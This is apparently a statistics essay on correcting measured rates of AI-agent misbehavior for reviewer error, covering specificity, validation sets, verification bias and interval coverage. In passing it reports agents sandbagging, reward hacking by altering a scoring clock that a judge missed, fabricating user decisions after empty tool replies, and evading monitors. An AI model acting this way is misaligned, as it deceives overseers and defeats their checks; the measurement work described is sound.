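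The error rates may also not carry over from the 200 skills to the other 31,000. The researchers found prompt injection (instructions that manipulate the agent) in 37 of the 200, and the scanner caught 78% of those. If the marketplaces were like the validation set, the scanner should have flagged at least 4,500 skills for prompt injection. It flagged 209, or 0.7%. Either the validation set contains far too many skills of this kind, or the scanner did much worse on the full collection, in which case the true share of flawed skills could be well above 26.5%.

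### Which input matters most

The next table shows what the formula returns for the running example's observed rate of 1.158% when the developer's figures for the reviewer are slightly different.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.0% | 0.20% |
| 70% | 99.0% | 0.23% |
| 90% | 99.0% | 0.18% |
| 80% | 98.9% | 0.07% |
| 80% | 99.1% | 0.33% |

Lowering specificity by 0.1 percentage points cuts the estimate by more than half, while lowering sensitivity by 10 points raises it by about a seventh. To raise the estimate to 0.33% by changing sensitivity alone, the developer would have to lower sensitivity to about 49%.

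A change of 0.1 percentage points in specificity changes the expected number of false flags by 10 per 10,000 clean transcripts, and the estimate is based on only the 16 flags left after the subtraction. Sensitivity affects only how much the formula scales up those 16.

Differentiating the formula shows that a small error in specificity changes the estimate by (1 − π) / J times the error, and a small error in sensitivity changes it by π / J times the error, in the opposite direction. The ratio of the first effect to the second is (1 − π) / π. At a true rate of 0.2%, an error in specificity changes the estimate about 500 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity. At the 26.5% that Liu and colleagues estimated, it changes the estimate slightly less than three times as much, and at 50% the two effects are equal. Someone correcting a rate of 0.2% needs to know specificity to within a few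 hundredths of a percentage point but needs only a rough value for sensitivity. Chance variation in the number of flags would add error even if the developer knew sensitivity and specificity exactly.

An error in specificity does much less harm when the developer compares two models, because the floor cancels out if the same error rates apply to both:

π₂ − π₁ = (p₂ − p₁) / J

A developer who wrongly believed that specificity was 98.9% would divide by 0.789 instead of 0.79 and get almost the same result. This works only if the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, an assumption that failed for the two models answering biology questions.

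Small losses of specificity also add up when a reviewer looks for many things at once. Challen and colleagues study tests that check for 20 strains of a bacterium and count a patient as positive if any of the 20 results is positive. With a specificity of 99.75% for each strain, the combined test wrongly flags nearly 5% of healthy patients. With 98% for each strain, it wrongly flags about a third of them, and when the true rate is 10%, about 40% of all patients test positive, almost regardless of sensitivity. A rubric that lists 20 kinds of misbehavior and flags a transcript for any of them has the same problem, at least if the false alarms on different items are independent. The formula therefore needs the specificity of the whole rubric, and a developer who uses the figure for a single item will subtract far too little.

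## Measuring reviewers' sensitivity and specificity

A developer measures a reviewer's error rates with a validation set, a collection of transcripts that have reference labels. The reviewer judges the transcripts without seeing the labels.

In *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of coding agents working on sabotaged code, an AI judge had to decide whether the agent warned its user about malicious behavior. Two people labeled a random sample of 192 transcripts, settled their disagreements, and found warnings in 20. The judge recognized 17 of these and reported a warning in 3 of the other 172, so its sensitivity was 85% and its false-positive rate was 1.7%. With three misses and three false positives, the judge also counted 20. The study presents this match as its most important result, but the errors cancelled only because the true rate was near 10%.

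### Where the reference labels come from

A developer can be sure that a transcript contains misbehavior by inserting it. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research, describes 2,904 transcripts made this way. An AI model edited real coding sessions to include a failure, such as a password written into a source file or an unauthorized deletion. A filter then removed implausible transcripts, including some in which a tool returned a result although the agent had never called it.

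Constructed transcripts work well for measuring sensitivity because a developer can make as many cases of misbehavior as needed. But the measured sensitivity applies to planted failures, and natural ones may be harder to spot. For its MALT dataset, METR instructed models to sabotage tasks or deliberately underperform (sandbag). The models often wrote in their reasoning that the user had told them to, so METR had another model delete those remarks. METR still describes the prompted examples as often obvious. It searched its existing runs for natural sandbagging and found none, so it could not check whether a judge that catches prompted sandbagging would also catch the natural kind.

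Constructed transcripts are much less useful for measuring specificity, because the label covers only the planted failure and the original session may have contained other misbehavior. The severity of a planted failure is also a matter of judgment. Apollo Research rated it with a pipeline of several models that were given the planted failure, and its staff agreed with the pipeline in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed. Apollo warns that this method is circular, since AI judges score well by agreeing with other AI models.

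A panel of experts with more time can label natural transcripts, even when the definition requires judgment, such as whether a reasonable user would have been misled. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, three annotators labeled each of 200 cases, and the majority decided the label. If three people each had the 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity of our usual reviewer and made mistakes independently, their majority vote would catch about 90% of real cases and wrongly flag 0.03% of clean transcripts.

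Real panels improve less than that, because experts tend to misjudge the same transcripts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) compares single reviews with three-person majorities at Pinterest, where reviewers decide whether posts break the site's rules. On two sets of posts with expert labels, the majority's false-positive rate was 1.9 and 1.3 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's, and its sensitivity was about 3 points higher on both. A single professional reviewer must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% and 1.3% of the clean posts in these sets.

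Some panels put extra effort into catching only one kind of error. In one batch that Zhang and colleagues studied, reviewers of the food-ordering agent raised 147 suspected issues, and verifiers told to refute them confirmed 85 and rejected 22. This check makes false alarms rarer among the reference labels, but a verifier who sees only suspected issues can't find problems the first reviewer missed.

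For factual claims, a log can be better evidence than any opinion. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* includes a session in which an agent was supposed to interview its user about a design. The question tool was broken and all sixteen calls came back empty, but the agent wrote down a dozen specific decisions and attributed them to the user. The sixteen empty replies are in the log, so no panel is needed to establish that the user made none of those decisions.

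Outcomes can also reveal misbehavior that readers miss. METR found some cases of reward hacking by investigating anomalous scores, and it reports that its AI judges did not flag a few obvious cases that it found by other methods. In one run, the agent altered the clock that the scoring program used, so that the agent's code appeared to run a thousand times faster. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10.

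Checks of this kind do not always show whether an agent misbehaved. An agent may lie about the price and still place the right order, or place the wrong order through an honest mistake. Zhang and colleagues note that comparing the final database with the intended result avoids a judge's missed cases but cannot show where the agent's behavior went wrong. A validation set built from suspicious outcomes also omits misbehavior that does not produce them. This may include deliberate underperformance, some of which METR thinks is undetectable from transcripts.

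### Why specificity is the expensive part

Suppose a reviewer flags none of the 300 clean transcripts in a validation set. The measured false-positive rate is zero, but a reviewer with a true rate of 1% would also flag none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So at the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could be as high as about 1%.

Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. If an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small rate f, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody had a given side effect, and warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that the drug can't cause the side effect.

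In the running example, a developer who assumed that the false positive rate really was zero would subtract nothing from the observed rate of 1.16%, divide by 0.80 and report a true rate of 1.4%, which is seven times the actual rate.

To show a false-positive rate below 0.1%, a reviewer has to review 3,000 clean transcripts without a false flag. One false flag raises the requirement to about 4,700 transcripts, and two raise it to about 6,300. A reviewer with a true false-positive rate of 0.05%, half that limit, still has only about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 clean transcripts without an error. At 8 to 12 minutes per transcript, one expert would need 400 to 600 hours to produce the reference labels for 3,000 transcripts.

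Measuring a rate that isn't close to zero takes even more transcripts. To estimate our reviewer's 1% false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points, a developer would need about 38,000 clean transcripts, nearly four times the size of the sample whose rate the developer wants to correct.

Real validation sets are much smaller. METR's reviewed collection has 1,014 clean transcripts, so a judge that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of about 0.3%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The researchers measured its specificity on 94 dissimilar pairs, of which it got 91 right, and used the result to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 1% to 9%. That uncertainty is tolerable when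 similar pairs are common, but it would be too large for measuring a misbehavior rate of 0.2%. Dobi and colleagues plan for this by deciding how much validation to do based on the number of clean items they need.

Clean transcripts are easy to find, and the only work is checking that they are clean. A random sample of 3,000 transcripts from the traffic in our example would contain about 2,994 clean ones and only about 6 real cases. Even a random sample of 10,000 would contain just 20 real cases, and if the reviewer caught 16 of those, the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. To collect 100 real cases by random sampling, the developer would have to check 50,000 transcripts.

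So a developer has to get real cases another way, either by constructing them or by giving suspicious-looking transcripts, such as those that mention failed tests, a higher chance of selection. At Pinterest, sampling by a computer-generated risk score raised the share of rule-breaking posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Dobi and colleagues then weight each post by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that oversampling risky posts doesn't inflate the estimated rate.

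When misbehavior is rare, a rough estimate of sensitivity is enough, so the misbehavior cases used to measure it can be fairly few and somewhat artificial. If a reviewer caught 80 of 100 such cases, the 95% interval for sensitivity would run from about 71% to 87%, which is precise enough for the running example.

### Rechecking only the flags

Rechecking only the transcripts that the reviewer flagged saves money and is a sensible way to remove false alarms from a published count, but it can't reveal the cases the reviewer missed. Transluce did something similar when it had a second AI model challenge every case that its judge had labeled severe, though it also used a small set of hand-labeled transcripts.

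Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. According to Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* (1999), doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only in people with at least one positive test. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* cites a review that found the bias in 15 of 42 pediatric studies from 1987 to 1989. The bias makes sensitivity look too high because the calculation omits the missed cases, and makes specificity look too low because it also omits most of the correctly passed cases.

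If experts rechecked only the 116 flagged transcripts in the running example, they would find 16 real cases and 100 clean transcripts. On those transcripts alone, the reviewer has 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity, because the reviewer flagged all of them.

The remedy is to recheck a random sample of the unflagged transcripts as well, and to weight each transcript by the number it represents. Suppose the experts read a random quarter of the 9,884 unflagged transcripts, or 2,471, and find one missed case. Each transcript in this sample represents four, so the missed case counts as 4 and the 2,470 clean transcripts count as 9,880. Each flagged transcript counts once because the experts read all of them.

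| | Real cases flagged | Real cases missed | Clean, flagged | Clean, passed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags only | 16 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| With the sample, no weights | 16 | 1 | 100 | 2,470 | 94% | 96.1% |
| With the sample, weighted | 16 | 4 | 100 | 9,880 | 80% | 99.0% |

The middle row shows why the weights matter. The experts checked the right transcripts, but flags make up 4.5% of their set and only 1.2% of the traffic, so both figures in that row are still biased. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the same idea in medicine, where Begg and Greenes proposed using the proportions of sick and healthy among the people doctors checked to estimate the numbers for everyone else.

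Weighting gives a reliable estimate of specificity, but its estimate of sensitivity depends heavily on how many of the few missed cases are sampled. If the traffic contains four missed cases, a random quarter has about a one-in-three chance of including none, and the estimated sensitivity would then be 100%. If it included two, the estimate would be 67%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* warns that the standard corrections become unreliable when there are few false negatives. Rare misbehavior usually produces few false negatives, which is another reason to measure sensitivity on constructed cases.

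The weighted count from this recheck already gives 16 + 4 = 20 real cases in the 10,000 transcripts, or 0.2%, so the developer doesn't need the Rogan-Gladen formula for them. The error rates are useful for later samples that nobody has rechecked.

A milder version of the bias arises when researchers recheck only the responses on which they and the AI judge disagree. For *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of AI models that invent nonexistent code, researchers labeled 138 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, then re-examined every disagreement. The final agreement was 94%. This rechecking can raise the judge's measured accuracy but never lower it, because nobody re-examines the responses that both got wrong. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well would solve the problem.

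### When live traffic differs from the validation set

Error rates can be measured perfectly and still be the wrong ones. Suppose our reviewer has a 0.5% false-positive rate on the validation set but 1% on live traffic, perhaps because the validation set contains fewer long and confusing sessions. The observed rate on live traffic is still 1.158%, and the correction gives

(0.01158 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.00658 / 0.795 = 0.83%

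The estimate is too high by about 0.6 percentage points, which is three times the true rate of 0.2%. A larger validation set of the same kind would make the developer more confident in the estimate without correcting this error.

Statisticians call an error rate transportable if it stays the same from one population to another. Sensitivity and specificity sometimes are, but precision isn't if the true rate changes. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports on a detector whose precision averaged 95.5% on two pools of data in which 100% and 82% of the items were positive. In a third pool, where 10.5% were positive, its precision was 18.3%. The researchers predicted 17.7% from the detector's error rates and the third pool's true rate. The close match supports their assumption that the false-positive rate was the same in every pool. It doesn't show that sensitivity was transportable, because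 they measured sensitivity separately in each pool.

A reviewer's overall false-positive rate can change with the mix of transcripts, even if the reviewer's accuracy on each type stays the same. Suppose a reviewer wrongly flags 0.5% of clean chats and 5% of clean coding sessions. If coding sessions make up 10% of the clean transcripts, the overall false-positive rate is 0.95%. If their share grows to 30%, the rate rises to 1.85%.

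Dobi and colleagues analyze a related problem at Pinterest, which wants to know what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. A popular post therefore counts for more than an obscure one. If the reviewer makes more errors on popular posts, a validation set that ignores popularity gives the wrong error rates. Suppose 1% of posts attract half of all views, and the reviewer wrongly flags 2% of the clean posts among them but only 0.2% of clean posts elsewhere. The false-positive rate is about 1.1% when weighted by views, but a validation set that ignores views would give about 0.22%. If sensitivity is 80% and the true rate is 0.2% of views, a correction using the 0.22% figure would give an estimate of 1.3%.

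They solve this by drawing the validation posts from the same probability design as the main sample and giving them the same weights. Each day, the system sends a random part of the day's sample to human reviewers. The error rates then apply to the same mix of posts as the measured rate, and the company can notice when they change. A developer counting transcripts could likewise send a random part of every sample to the expert panel. However, random samples contain few real cases, so this keeps specificity up to date much better than sensitivity.

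Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, propose a different method, based on probabilities instead of flags, for populations whose makeup changes. An AI judge is calibrated if, for example, 10% of the transcripts to which it assigns a 10% chance of misbehavior really contain it. But that 10% could be an average of 5% for chats and 15% for coding sessions. If the live traffic consisted entirely of coding sessions, the judge's estimate of 10% would be too low. Multicalibration requires the probabilities to be right within each kind of transcript as well. The developer can then estimate the true rate by averaging the probabilities over the new traffic, whatever its mix of transcripts.

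In a simulation by Linder and colleagues, standard methods became more biased as the population differed more from the calibration data, while the bias of the multicalibrated estimate stayed near zero. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias in two tests on real data, one estimating employment in different US states and the other using a language model to classify political texts from four countries. Linder and colleagues caution that the calibration data should cover the main ways the new population may differ. If a judge is calibrated only on chats and short coding sessions, for example, the method doesn't guarantee low bias on sessions that last all day.

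The guarantee also covers only changes in the mix of sessions. It assumes that transcripts with the same features are as likely to contain misbehavior as before, but a new model may misbehave more often in the same kind of session. In the running example, about 14% of flagged transcripts and 0.04% of unflagged ones are real cases. Suppose the true rate doubles from 0.2% to 0.4% while the reviewer and the mix of sessions stay the same. Applying the old percentages to the new flags gives an estimate of only 0.22%. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives 0.4%, because sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. More detailed features would help multicalibration only if they reflected the increase.

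*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) pairs each estimation technique with the property that must stay the same between the calibration data and the new data. When a developer compares two model releases, I expect both the mix of sessions and the rate of misbehavior within each kind of session to change, so neither method is safe without some newly labeled transcripts.

### When the reference labels are wrong

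So far the reference labels have been correct. When a label is wrong, the reviewer is marked wrong for disagreeing with it and right for making the same mistake. The next table shows what happens if the 10,000 transcripts of the running example serve as the validation set and the experts who label them make some mistakes.

| Reference labels | Measured sensitivity | Measured false-positive rate | Corrected estimate |
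|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 80% | 1.00% | 0.20% |
| Miss 10 of the 20 real cases, 8 of which the reviewer flagged | 80% | 1.08% | 0.10% |
| Count 30 of the reviewer's false flags as real cases | 92% | 0.70% | 0.50% |

In the second row, eight of the reviewer's correct flags look like false alarms. This lowers measured specificity by only 0.08 percentage points, from 99.00% to 98.92%, but that halves the estimate. In the third row, the experts and the reviewer have made the same mistake, perhaps by labeling honest repairs to broken tests as cheating. The reviewer seems better than before on both measures, but the estimate is two and a half times the true rate.

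The corrected estimates in the last column match the rates the experts would have reported, with 10 cases in the second row and 50 in the third. Apart from chance variation, this is always true when the validation set is a random sample of the traffic. The correction converts the reviewer's count into the count the reference labelers would have produced, so it reproduces any error in their count.

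*AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, shows how much the choice of labeler can matter. An AI model classified 23.3% of the posts as educational. The corrected figure was 19.5% with the final labels, which settled disagreements between two annotators. It was 12.7% with the first annotator's labels alone and 24.0% with the second's. The first annotator labeled 144 posts "other or unclear", compared with 77 in the final labels.

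Presuming transcripts are clean because nobody has noticed a problem is riskier. Besides its reviewed transcripts, MALT contains 8,229 that METR presumes to be benign, with an expected label error rate of 6%. If 6% do contain misbehavior, our usual reviewer would correctly flag about 395 of those and wrongly flag about 77 of the clean ones. All 472 flags would count as false positives under the presumed labels, so the reviewer's specificity would appear to be 94.3% instead of 99%. METR avoids this by testing its AI judges only on the reviewed transcripts.

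The same shortcut is useless for ordinary traffic with a true rate of 0.2%. If the developer presumes every transcript is clean, every flag counts as a false alarm, so the measured false-positive rate equals the observed rate and the corrected estimate is zero whatever the true rate is.

Careful experts reduce these errors but have trouble with the transcripts that matter most. Dobi and colleagues found that the false positives at Pinterest were typically borderline posts, close to what the rules forbid. If that also holds for AI transcripts, many of the reviewer's 100 false flags will be cases on which reasonable experts disagree. If a panel drew the line slightly differently and counted just 20 of them as misbehavior, the true rate would double.

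## Why corrected estimates are unstable and can fall below zero

The corrected estimate can be far from the true rate even if the reference labels are all correct and the reviewer makes errors at the same rates on live traffic as on the validation set. The developer counts flags in one sample of traffic and measures the reviewer's error rates on a limited number of labeled transcripts, so both measurements vary by chance. When misbehavior is rare, this variation is often larger than the true rate.

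### Three sources of chance error

Rogan and Gladen also worked out how much the estimate varies. Their formula, as Edwards and colleagues give it, is

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/r] / J²

Here n is the number of transcripts sampled from traffic, m is the number of validation transcripts with misbehavior, and r is the number of clean ones. The square root of the variance is the standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate typically is from the true rate.

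The terms correspond, in order, to the observed rate, sensitivity and specificity, each of which the developer measured on a finite sample. The weights π² and (1 − π)² reflect how strongly errors in sensitivity and specificity affect the estimate. At a true rate of 0.2%, π² is 0.000004 and (1 − π)² is nearly one, so uncertainty about sensitivity hardly matters and uncertainty about specificity counts almost in full.

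Suppose the developer in the running example measured the reviewer on 100 transcripts with misbehavior and 1,000 clean ones.

| Source of error | Measured on | Standard error from this source alone |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 10,000 transcripts | 0.14 points |
| Sensitivity | 100 transcripts with misbehavior | 0.01 points |
| Specificity | 1,000 clean transcripts | 0.40 points |
| All three together | | 0.42 points |

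The standard error of 0.42 percentage points is about twice the true rate of 0.2%. If the developer knew specificity exactly, the standard error would fall to about 0.14 points. The table's other rows don't sum to the last one because they are standard errors, and only variances add.

Reviewing a million transcripts instead of 10,000 would lower the standard error only from 0.42 to 0.40 points, because the uncertainty in the specificity estimate would stay the same. In *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity*, Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020) make the same point about disease surveys, whose uncertainty does not shrink to zero as more people are tested unless the validation data grow too.

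The developer would need about 63,000 clean transcripts to reduce the specificity term to 0.05 points. At 8 to 12 minutes each, one expert would need at least four years to read them. Traffic sampling would then be the main source of uncertainty, and reducing that term to 0.05 points too would take about 73,000 reviewed transcripts. A more specific reviewer would greatly reduce the number of clean transcripts needed, to about 6,200 if the false-positive rate were 0.1% instead of 1%.

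The variance is divided by J², so the standard error doubles when J halves. Correction adds about a quarter to the standard error at J = 0.79 but multiplies it by 11 at J = 0.09, which is roughly the value Fiedler measured for an AI judge on Gemma 3's biology answers. Using shared error rates for Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 had produced a false gap between them. Measuring the rates separately removed that gap, but the 95% interval for the difference then ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide for the judge's labels to give much information about how the models compare.

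In the HIV survey described earlier, the correction lowered the rate from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About 80% of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, which is based on a different study of 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. With the same 225 rapid tests in the survey, the corrected rate would have been 5.7% if none of the 32 had tested positive and −1.0% if two had.

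### How an estimate falls below zero

The numerator of the Rogan-Gladen estimator is the observed rate minus the false-positive rate. The estimate is therefore negative whenever the reviewer flags a smaller share of transcripts than the developer expects from false alarms alone. If our reviewer flags 90 of 10,000 transcripts and the developer uses a false-positive rate of 1%, the result is

(0.0090 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.79 = −0.13%

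Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, note that the corrected estimate can also exceed 100%, which happens when the observed rate is above the sensitivity. This is not a concern when measuring rare misbehavior.

Negative estimates are common even when nothing has gone wrong. In the running example, the estimate is zero or below about 7% of the time when specificity is known exactly, and about 31% of the time when specificity is measured on 1,000 clean transcripts. On average, the reviewer wrongly flags about 10 of the 1,000, but by chance it flags 12 or more in about 30% of validation sets. Twelve false flags imply a false-positive rate of 1.2%. This is more than the 1.16% of traffic that the reviewer typically flags, so subtracting it gives a negative estimate.

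If the true rate is 0.2%, estimates of −0.2% and 0.6% are both off by 0.4 points, and chance produces errors of that size in both directions. But only the negative estimate looks like a mistake, so a developer who gets it will probably label more transcripts, while one who gets 0.6% may well publish it. If developers recheck only the impossible results, the published estimates will be too high on average, even though each calculation was correct.

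### Chance or wrong inputs

A negative estimate can also mean that the measured error rates don't apply to the traffic. Perhaps the validation set contained unusually confusing transcripts, or reviewers became more lenient after the developer measured their error rates. Flor and colleagues advise against correcting in such cases until someone has clarified whether the accuracy figures are reliable and relevant. They cite an Australian survey of infection with the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* that published only uncorrected figures. Correcting for the test's error rates would have given negative estimates for two age groups.

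A negative estimate isn't proof of bad inputs, because chance alone can produce one. In a simulation of about a million data sets, the test worked exactly as well in the survey as in the validation study, and 4% of the corrected estimates still fell below zero or above 100%. That share depends on the simulation's settings, which spread true rates evenly from 0% to 100%. It would be much higher for rare conditions.

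A developer can tell the two explanations apart by calculating how likely such a low count would be if the traffic contained no misbehavior, which is when the reviewer should raise the fewest flags. If the false-positive rate is 1%, a reviewer would raise 90 or fewer flags on 10,000 clean transcripts about 17% of the time, so a count of 90 would not be surprising. The reviewer would almost never raise 40 or fewer, so a count of 40 would mean that the 1% figure is wrong for this traffic.

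The 1% false-positive rate is usually itself an estimate, so the fair comparison is between two counts. *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues, 2021) mentions an exact test for whether a sample's positive rate is higher than the false-positive rate, and the test works equally well for checking whether it is lower. Suppose a reviewer flags 40 of 10,000 traffic transcripts and 10 of 1,000 clean ones. If the underlying rate were the same in both sets, each of the 50 flags would have a one-in-11 chance of coming from the clean set, so we would expect about 4.5 there. The chance of seeing 10 or more is only about 1%, which is a reason to investigate the reviewer. With 90 flags in the traffic, that chance would be 42%, and the next step would be to collect more data.

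Repeating the measurement also helps, but the developer has to repeat the validation by labeling more clean transcripts, preferably from the traffic itself. New traffic alone can't distinguish a wrong specificity from an unlucky validation sample. If the corrected estimate is negative for eight weeks in a row, for example, a single unlucky draw of 12 or 13 false flags could explain all eight results if they share one validation set.

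A developer who is unsure about specificity may try a range of values. Edwards and colleagues advise dropping any value that gives a negative estimate, which is equivalent to applying the ceiling on the false-positive rate described earlier. In the running example, this excludes every specificity below 98.84%. I would keep values slightly below this cutoff, because a reviewer with a specificity of 98.7% would raise 116 or fewer flags on 10,000 clean transcripts about 12% of the time.

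A positive estimate can still come from wrong inputs. When the validation set made the reviewer look better than they were on live traffic, the running example's estimate came out at 0.83%, which is four times the true rate but plausible enough not to alarm anyone. Only errors in the opposite direction, which make the reviewer look worse than they are, can push the estimate below zero.

### Negative value, zero or upper limit

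According to Flor and colleagues, the usual practice is to set negative estimates to zero, because a share can't be negative. For a single estimate, this always moves the figure closer to the true rate, which is zero or more.

Cutting off negative estimates at zero becomes a problem when someone averages the results. The average comes out too high, because the negative estimates no longer balance the overestimates. The next table shows the average estimate when a developer repeats the running example many times, each time with a new sample and a new set of 1,000 clean transcripts.

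| True rate | Average with negative values kept | Average after cutting off at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 0% | 0.17% |
| 0.1% | about 0.1% | 0.22% |
| 0.2% | about 0.2% | 0.29% |
| 1% | about 1% | 1.00% |

If negative estimates are cut off at zero, a model that never misbehaves would appear, on average, to misbehave in 0.17% of transcripts, nearly the rate in our running example. If a developer measured 20 kinds of misbehavior this way and added up the results, a perfectly behaved model would get an average total of about 3.3%. The cutoff also distorts comparisons, because when the true rate falls by half, from 0.2% to 0.1%, the average estimate falls by only about a quarter. At a true rate of 1% the problem disappears, because the estimate almost never falls below zero.

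This bias grows with the standard error, so a small validation set makes a model with no misbehavior look worse. For such a model, the average estimate after setting negative values to zero is about 0.4 times the standard error. That average is 0.17% here, but would be 0.05% if specificity were known exactly.

The remedy is to keep negative values in any table that others may average, and to replace a negative value with zero only in the final average, if at all. However, averaging removes only errors that differ from one estimate to the next. If every weekly estimate uses the same validation set, and the reviewer happened to raise 12 false flags in it instead of 10, then every weekly estimate is about 0.25 points too low, and so is the yearly average.

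Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for veterinary surveys, displays "<0" for a negative estimate, with a note that the result is inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. This is better than displaying a plain zero because it shows the reader that something needs explaining. But it hides how far below zero the estimate is, and an estimate of −5% warrants a very different response from one of −0.05%.

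For a single headline figure, an upper limit is usually the most useful choice because readers can act on it, whereas they can't act on a negative rate. With 90 flags in 10,000 transcripts and 10 false flags in 1,000 clean ones, the estimate is −0.13% and the standard error is 0.42 points. The one-sided 95% upper limit is −0.13 + 1.645 × 0.42, or about 0.56%.

The upper limit has to account for uncertainty about specificity. If the developer treated 99% as exact, the same 90 flags would give an upper limit of 0.07%, a third of the running example's true rate. With 80 flags, even the upper limit would be below zero. An upper limit that seems too low for the amount of data should therefore make a reader suspicious, since the most likely cause is an unlucky count or a wrong specificity. Readers also can't average upper limits or compare them to find out which of two models is better, because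 a model with a small validation set will have a high limit whatever its behavior. The best report gives the estimate, even if it is negative, together with an interval.

### Which intervals can be trusted

A method for computing 95% intervals should produce intervals that contain the true rate in 95% of repeated studies. The share that actually do is called the method's coverage. When the true rate is near zero, the common methods often have coverage below 95%, and some have coverage very far below it.

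The worst mistake is to treat the corrected estimate as a direct count. If the developer had directly counted 20 cases in 10,000 transcripts, the standard error would be 0.045 percentage points. The actual standard error in the running example is more than nine times as large, so a confidence interval based on the smaller figure would contain the true rate only about one time in six.

Treating specificity as exactly known is a more defensible version of the same mistake. Ausvet discloses that its calculator does this. In the running example, this assumption would give an interval from about −0.07% to 0.47%. If the specificity had actually been estimated from 1,000 clean transcripts, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate slightly less than half the time.

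The normal approximation takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, using the full variance formula. For the running example, this gives −0.62% to 1.02%. About 93% of such intervals contain the true rate, and about six in seven of the rest lie entirely above it. When the validation set happens to contain few false flags, the developer subtracts too little, which makes the estimate too high. The low measured false-positive rate also makes the calculated standard error too small, so the interval is too narrow.

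With only 300 clean transcripts, coverage drops to about 88%, and some intervals miss the true rate by a wide margin. In roughly 5% of cases, the reviewer flags none of the 300, so Sp(1 − Sp) is zero and the specificity term drops out of the formula. The formula therefore gives its narrowest intervals when the validation set is most misleading. In these cases, the developer gets the estimate of 1.4% mentioned earlier, with an interval from 1.2% to 1.7%, when the true rate is 0.2%.

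The food-ordering check that Zhang and colleagues studied failed none of 100 conversations. With their assumed sensitivity of about 20% and perfect specificity, the corrected estimate and its standard error are both zero, as if the developer had proved that the agent made no mistakes. If the assumed specificity is 95% instead, the estimate is −33%.

An upper limit doesn't help here either. Zhang and colleagues put the 95% upper limit on the share of conversations that the check marks as failing at 3.7%. Dividing by a sensitivity of 20% would give a limit of about 18% for the true rate. But the check caught none of the 23 defects that human reviewers confirmed, so its sensitivity to them could be anywhere from zero to 14%. If the sensitivity is 3.7% or less, every conversation could be faulty, so the correction is uninformative.

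The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. It draws new counts at random from the observed data thousands of times, recalculates the estimate each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Fiedler draws the validation transcripts and the traffic separately, so the interval reflects both kinds of uncertainty. When comparing two models that answered the same questions, he draws questions at random and keeps both models' answers to each one together. The simple bootstrap still has the normal approximation's main weakness. If a validation set contains no false flags, every set drawn from it will also contain none.

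*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* has 65,704 pairs of criticisms to compare, but they come from only 82 papers. Pairs from the same paper are not independent, since a paper with one glaring flaw will produce many similar criticisms. Bootstrapping by drawing individual pairs would therefore make the data seem far more informative than they are. A cluster bootstrap draws whole papers instead and keeps all the pairs from each.

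The AI judge's errors on the 94 validation pairs need separate random draws. Three errors in 94 give a false-positive rate of 3.2% with a standard error of 1.8 points. That is tolerable for pairs from two AI reviewers, 21.0% of which the study found similar, but it is a serious problem for pairs from two human reviewers, where the figure was 3.1%.

Transcripts are also clustered by user. In Transluce's coding sessions, one person accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion. A bootstrap that drew sessions individually would not capture how much the rate depends on whether that person is in the sample. Suppose 10,000 transcripts come from 1,000 users, ten from each, and the correlation between two transcripts from the same user is 0.1. The variance of the observed rate is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times what the formula assumes, and its contribution to the standard error rises from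 0.14 to 0.19 points.

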